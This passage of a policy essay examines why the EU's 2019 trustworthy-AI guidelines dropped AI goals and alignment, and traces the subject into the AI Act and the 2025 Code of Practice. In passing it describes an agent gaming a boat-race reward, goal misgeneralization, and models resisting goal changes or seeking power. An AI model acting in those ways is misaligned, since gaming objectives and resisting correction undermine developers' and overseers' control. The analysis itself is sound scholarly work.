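If inherited law shaped the list, the requirements should be most detailed where the law was detailed. The evidence partly supports this. The group repeated the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR and the directive's definitions of discrimination, but explicability and robustness are just as prominent and have no clear source in legislation. Pachl also pointed out to Klöver and Fanta that the group had no academic expert on data protection. The GDPR's influence therefore probably came from its well-known text rather than from specialists who could see AI only in terms of data protection.

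The prediction that lists without a legal model would mention goals more often remains untested. The Asilomar drafters started from different texts than the others, but they also held different beliefs about AI, so comparing the lists can't separate the effects of the two.

If legal categories kept goals off the list, the group should also have recast a proposal about goals in legal terms or dropped it. What happened to section 5.5 undermines this prediction, because the reason given in the final footnote is that many people found the concerns unrealistic.

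One detail of the draft supports the claim that inherited legal categories kept goals off the list. The High-Level Expert Group on AI introduced its critical concerns as uses, sectors or contexts of AI that conflict with "the rights and principles set out above". A system that changes its own goals is not a use of AI, and no right in the Charter obviously covers it. The group therefore had to justify section 5.5 with a general approach to risk, and the subject fitted badly into a chapter based on rights. The draft still included the section, but the poor fit may have made it easier to cut.

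This test is also imperfect because section 5.5 did not propose a goal requirement. Neither Smuha nor Metzinger describes anyone suggesting that developers of existing systems should show what goals those systems pursue. The closest the draft came to such a requirement was the sentence about systems whose feedback becomes sparser, and nobody has explained why it was there or what happened to it.

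### Recital 110 and the Code of Practice

Path dependence also predicts that goals would enter EU rules later, through a new instrument that left the old list intact. This prediction has support, but the evidence for lock-in is weaker than it looks.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Act adopted in 2024 has a chapter on such models. Its Recital 110 describes the systemic risks that the most powerful ones might pose. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves and models that train other models. Article 55 sets out the duty to assess and reduce such risks. The subject of footnote 20 thus returned to an official European text five years after the group cut it.

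The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how developers can do this. Signing is voluntary, but signatories with the most powerful models must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

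Signatories to the Code also have to consider a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, as well as its capabilities. The Code's examples include misalignment with human intent, resisting changes to the model's goals and seeking power. An evaluator therefore has to study what a model tends to do when it has a choice, which takes much the same evidence as a requirement about goals would. But the Code does not require proof that a model's learned goals match what its developers intended. A signatory may release a model with some bad tendencies if other measures, such as monitoring, keep the systemic risk acceptable.

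None of this would apply to the ticket agent. A small system trained on support tickets is not a general-purpose model, and closing tickets too early is not a systemic risk. If the supplier had built the agent on a large model, that model's developer would have duties, but they would hardly cover a broadband company's unresolved complaints.

Meanwhile the old structure has stayed in place. A recital of the AI Act still repeats the seven headings of 2019, and Articles 9 to 15 still rely on intended purpose. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but legislators also had a practical reason for a separate chapter, since general-purpose models fitted badly into rules based on intended purpose. They were willing to change existing text when they saw a need, and during the same negotiations they rewrote the definition of an AI system to include implicit objectives.

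The new chapter also inherited a category, "systemic risk", from earlier EU digital law. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. Papakonstantinou and De Hert attribute much of that Act's content to path dependency, because it built on the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Legislators could thus use a borrowed legal term to help add concerns about alignment to the AI Act, which shows that inherited categories can also bring subjects in.

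Lock-in can explain why the requirements for high-risk systems did not change when the EU began to regulate alignment, but it did not keep alignment out of EU law for long.

### Disagreement and the consensus rule

The best-documented rival explanation is that members disagreed about whether general AI was realistic and had to adopt their text by consensus. With the deadline close, a few determined members on either side could therefore hold up the whole document, and the easiest solution was wording that both sides could accept. The final footnote reads like such a compromise, since it says that some people take the concerns seriously and many others do not.

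This explains the loss of section 5.5 very well, but the missing requirement only indirectly. People can ask whether a ticket agent is closing tickets or solving problems without believing in general AI. A sceptic could even have preferred that question because it concerns existing products. The dispute mattered because both sides treated a system's goals as part of a debate about the distant future. Footnote 20 mentioned value alignment only in connection with self-improving general AI, next to footnotes on conscious machines and their suffering. Once members saw the subject this way, anyone who found conscious machines far-fetched had a reason to dismiss goals too.

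The consensus rule also did not remove every disputed idea. Beneficence was almost as controversial, but much of it survived under another heading. A modest sentence about checking what systems have learned might have survived the same way if someone had separated it from general AI.

### The systems of 2018

Members might also have left goals out because the systems they knew did not seem to have any. Both versions include the sentence that current AI needs people to specify its targets, so both sides probably accepted it. It also matches the group's definition of AI, in which people give the system its goal.

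Even in 2016, a narrow system could already pursue something nobody wanted. That December, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the developers expected the agent to finish the race in order to score well. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored about 20% more on average than human players. The developers had specified the agent's goal precisely, but it was the wrong goal. A list of requirements could have included a check for this.

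The explanation works better for learned goals that differ from the specified objective. A well-known demonstration came only in 2021, in a paper by Langosco and colleagues on "goal misgeneralization". They trained an agent on a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. The reward was well chosen for the training levels, but the agent had learned a different goal. An expert in 2018 could have foreseen such cases, but had fewer examples to show sceptical colleagues.

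The lack of accepted tests was a related difficulty. The Commission wanted practical guidance, and as Smuha recounts, the group was reluctant to release even its assessment list before testing it on real cases. A requirement that nobody knew how to check would have been unwelcome. Yet the group required explainability, although research had not yet produced a satisfactory method. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, told Klöver and Fanta that the group's work had above all shown that explainability needed more research. The group could therefore have included another requirement that lacked a satisfactory method. It may have made an exception for explainability because the idea already had strong support, including in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

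### What the Commission asked for

When the Commission called for members of the expert group in March 2018, it said the guidelines would cover subjects such as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and democracy, and, more broadly, AI's effects on Charter rights. Most of the seven headings are recognisable in this description. The group could add other subjects, but someone had to argue for them.

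The Commission also wanted to promote the use of European AI. Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, that Europe had already lost parts of the technological race to the United States and China, so ethically trustworthy technology was to become its selling point. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in its draft that it wanted to help develop "a unique brand of AI". A warning that future systems might stop sharing human values would have fit poorly with that brand. Some respondents to the consultation already thought the draft was too gloomy. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, objected to its negative tone and did not want the guidelines to "encourage alarmists to delay progress".

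But the mandate did not force the group to leave the subject out. The group discussed lethal autonomous weapons in both versions of the guidelines and supported the European Parliament's call for a common position on them. Yet these weapons were even further from the Commission's plans for European industry, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The guidelines were also voluntary, so limits on the EU's power to legislate did not apply.

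The explanation based on the mandate also overlaps with the legal one. The Commission referred to the Charter when it described the group's task, so familiar legal categories could have influenced the list before the group first met.

### Who was in the room

Industry was the largest bloc in the group, and Klöver and Fanta count only four ethics experts. This put any subject that needed an advocate at a disadvantage.

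It did have advocates. One member of the group, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference. Metzinger had published a proposal for worldwide rules, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2018), in a European Parliament volume before the group first met. Researchers outside the group took part in the consultation, including Avin and Belfield, who wrote *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* on behalf of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge.

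These people were few, but they kept the subject on the agenda until the final hour, so it does not seem that the others simply ignored them. Their choice of topic may have mattered more than their number. Metzinger told the journalists that he was mainly concerned about systems that become independent or develop consciousness or a morality of their own, though he conceded that this was very unlikely. The passage he and others defended would have warned about future systems without requiring anything of the supplier of a ticket agent. More advocates like them might have saved section 5.5, but the list might still have had no goal requirement.

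### Could a machine's goal belong to anyone?

Law in general, not just the GDPR, recognises only the purposes of people and organisations because it addresses persons. A lawyer may therefore have no legal category for a goal that belongs to an AI system alone.

The EU was debating this question while the expert group worked. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for repairing damage they caused. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields opposed the idea in an open letter. A common fear was that manufacturers would use the status to avoid liability.

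The Commission did not take up the proposal. A separate expert group on liability concluded in November 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, since existing people or organisations could be held responsible for the harm. In October 2020, Parliament itself said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Papakonstantinou and De Hert, by then in the minority, disagreed in a blog post subtitled "Why the European Parliament Got It Wrong".

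In this context, a reference to a machine's own goals could easily seem like a first step towards blaming the machine. The group had the same worry about artificial moral agents, which it thought could conflict with keeping responsibility "in the hands of humans". The revision also focused more on people. Some commenters had objected that only a person can be trusted, and Smuha reports that the group explained in response that trustworthy AI includes the people and processes around a system.

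This explains why nobody proposed duties for the systems themselves, but not why nobody proposed a duty for developers to check what their systems pursue. The law has long held people responsible for the tendencies of things that are not persons. Under an old rule of English common law, a dog's owner was liable for a bite if he knew that the dog tended to attack people. The court had to consider the dog's character, but the owner paid the damages. A requirement concerning a system's goals would work the same way, with the supplier in place of the owner.

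Metzinger's views show that the two questions are separate. In extracts published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Yet he fought harder than almost anyone to keep the risks of independent machines in the guidelines. The 2025 Code supports the same conclusion. It describes models that pursue goals and resist changes to those goals, but it places every duty on the company that develops the model.

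### Which explanations can hold together?

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they concern different stages of the group's work. The group started with subjects from the Commission's request and the Charter. Each was already tied to a recognised right or a familiar harm, so privacy, for example, could reach the list without anyone having to argue for it. A system's goals had no such support, so someone had to argue for including them. Those who did tied the subject to general AI, which many colleagues found unrealistic, and the group, bound by its consensus rule, cut the subject to a paragraph and a footnote.

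In this combined account, the law matters mainly because it made other subjects easier to include, which is a smaller role than keeping goals off the list. This smaller role is hard to prove because it depends on a proposal that nobody made, as far as the published accounts show.

Some explanations compete. A member who believed that current systems had no goals of their own had no reason to worry about how to test for them, so doubts about such goals and a lack of tests cannot both have been decisive for the same person, but they could have influenced different members of a group of 52. Metzinger's complaint about industry and Smuha's observation that the divisions crossed stakeholder groups are also hard to reconcile as explanations for the loss of section 5.5. Smuha's fits the reported threats by two academics better.

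Between 2018 and 2025, the EU's basic legal categories changed little. Controllers still had purposes, products still had intended uses, and machines still had no legal personality. AI systems and expert opinion about them changed a great deal over the same period, and the EU went from calling such concerns unrealistic in a footnote to telling developers, in a code, to look for misalignment. This suggests that members' beliefs about AI did more than legal categories to keep goals off the 2019 list.

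Other changes complicate the comparison. Researchers had better tests by 2025, and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who had warned publicly about loss of control, helped draft the Code. The Code also applies only to the most powerful models, where the subject had been most visible.

Inherited legal categories explain the gap in the binding 2024 rules for ordinary high-risk systems better than the gap in the voluntary list of 2019. By 2024, legislators knew that a system's objectives could be implicit and could differ from its intended purpose, because they wrote this into the recital on the definition of AI. Yet they set no standard for those objectives in Articles 9 to 15. Those articles cover recruitment programs and credit scoring, so doubts about general AI cannot explain the omission. The drafters had built the articles around intended purpose, and product law offered no ready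 model for testing learned goals.
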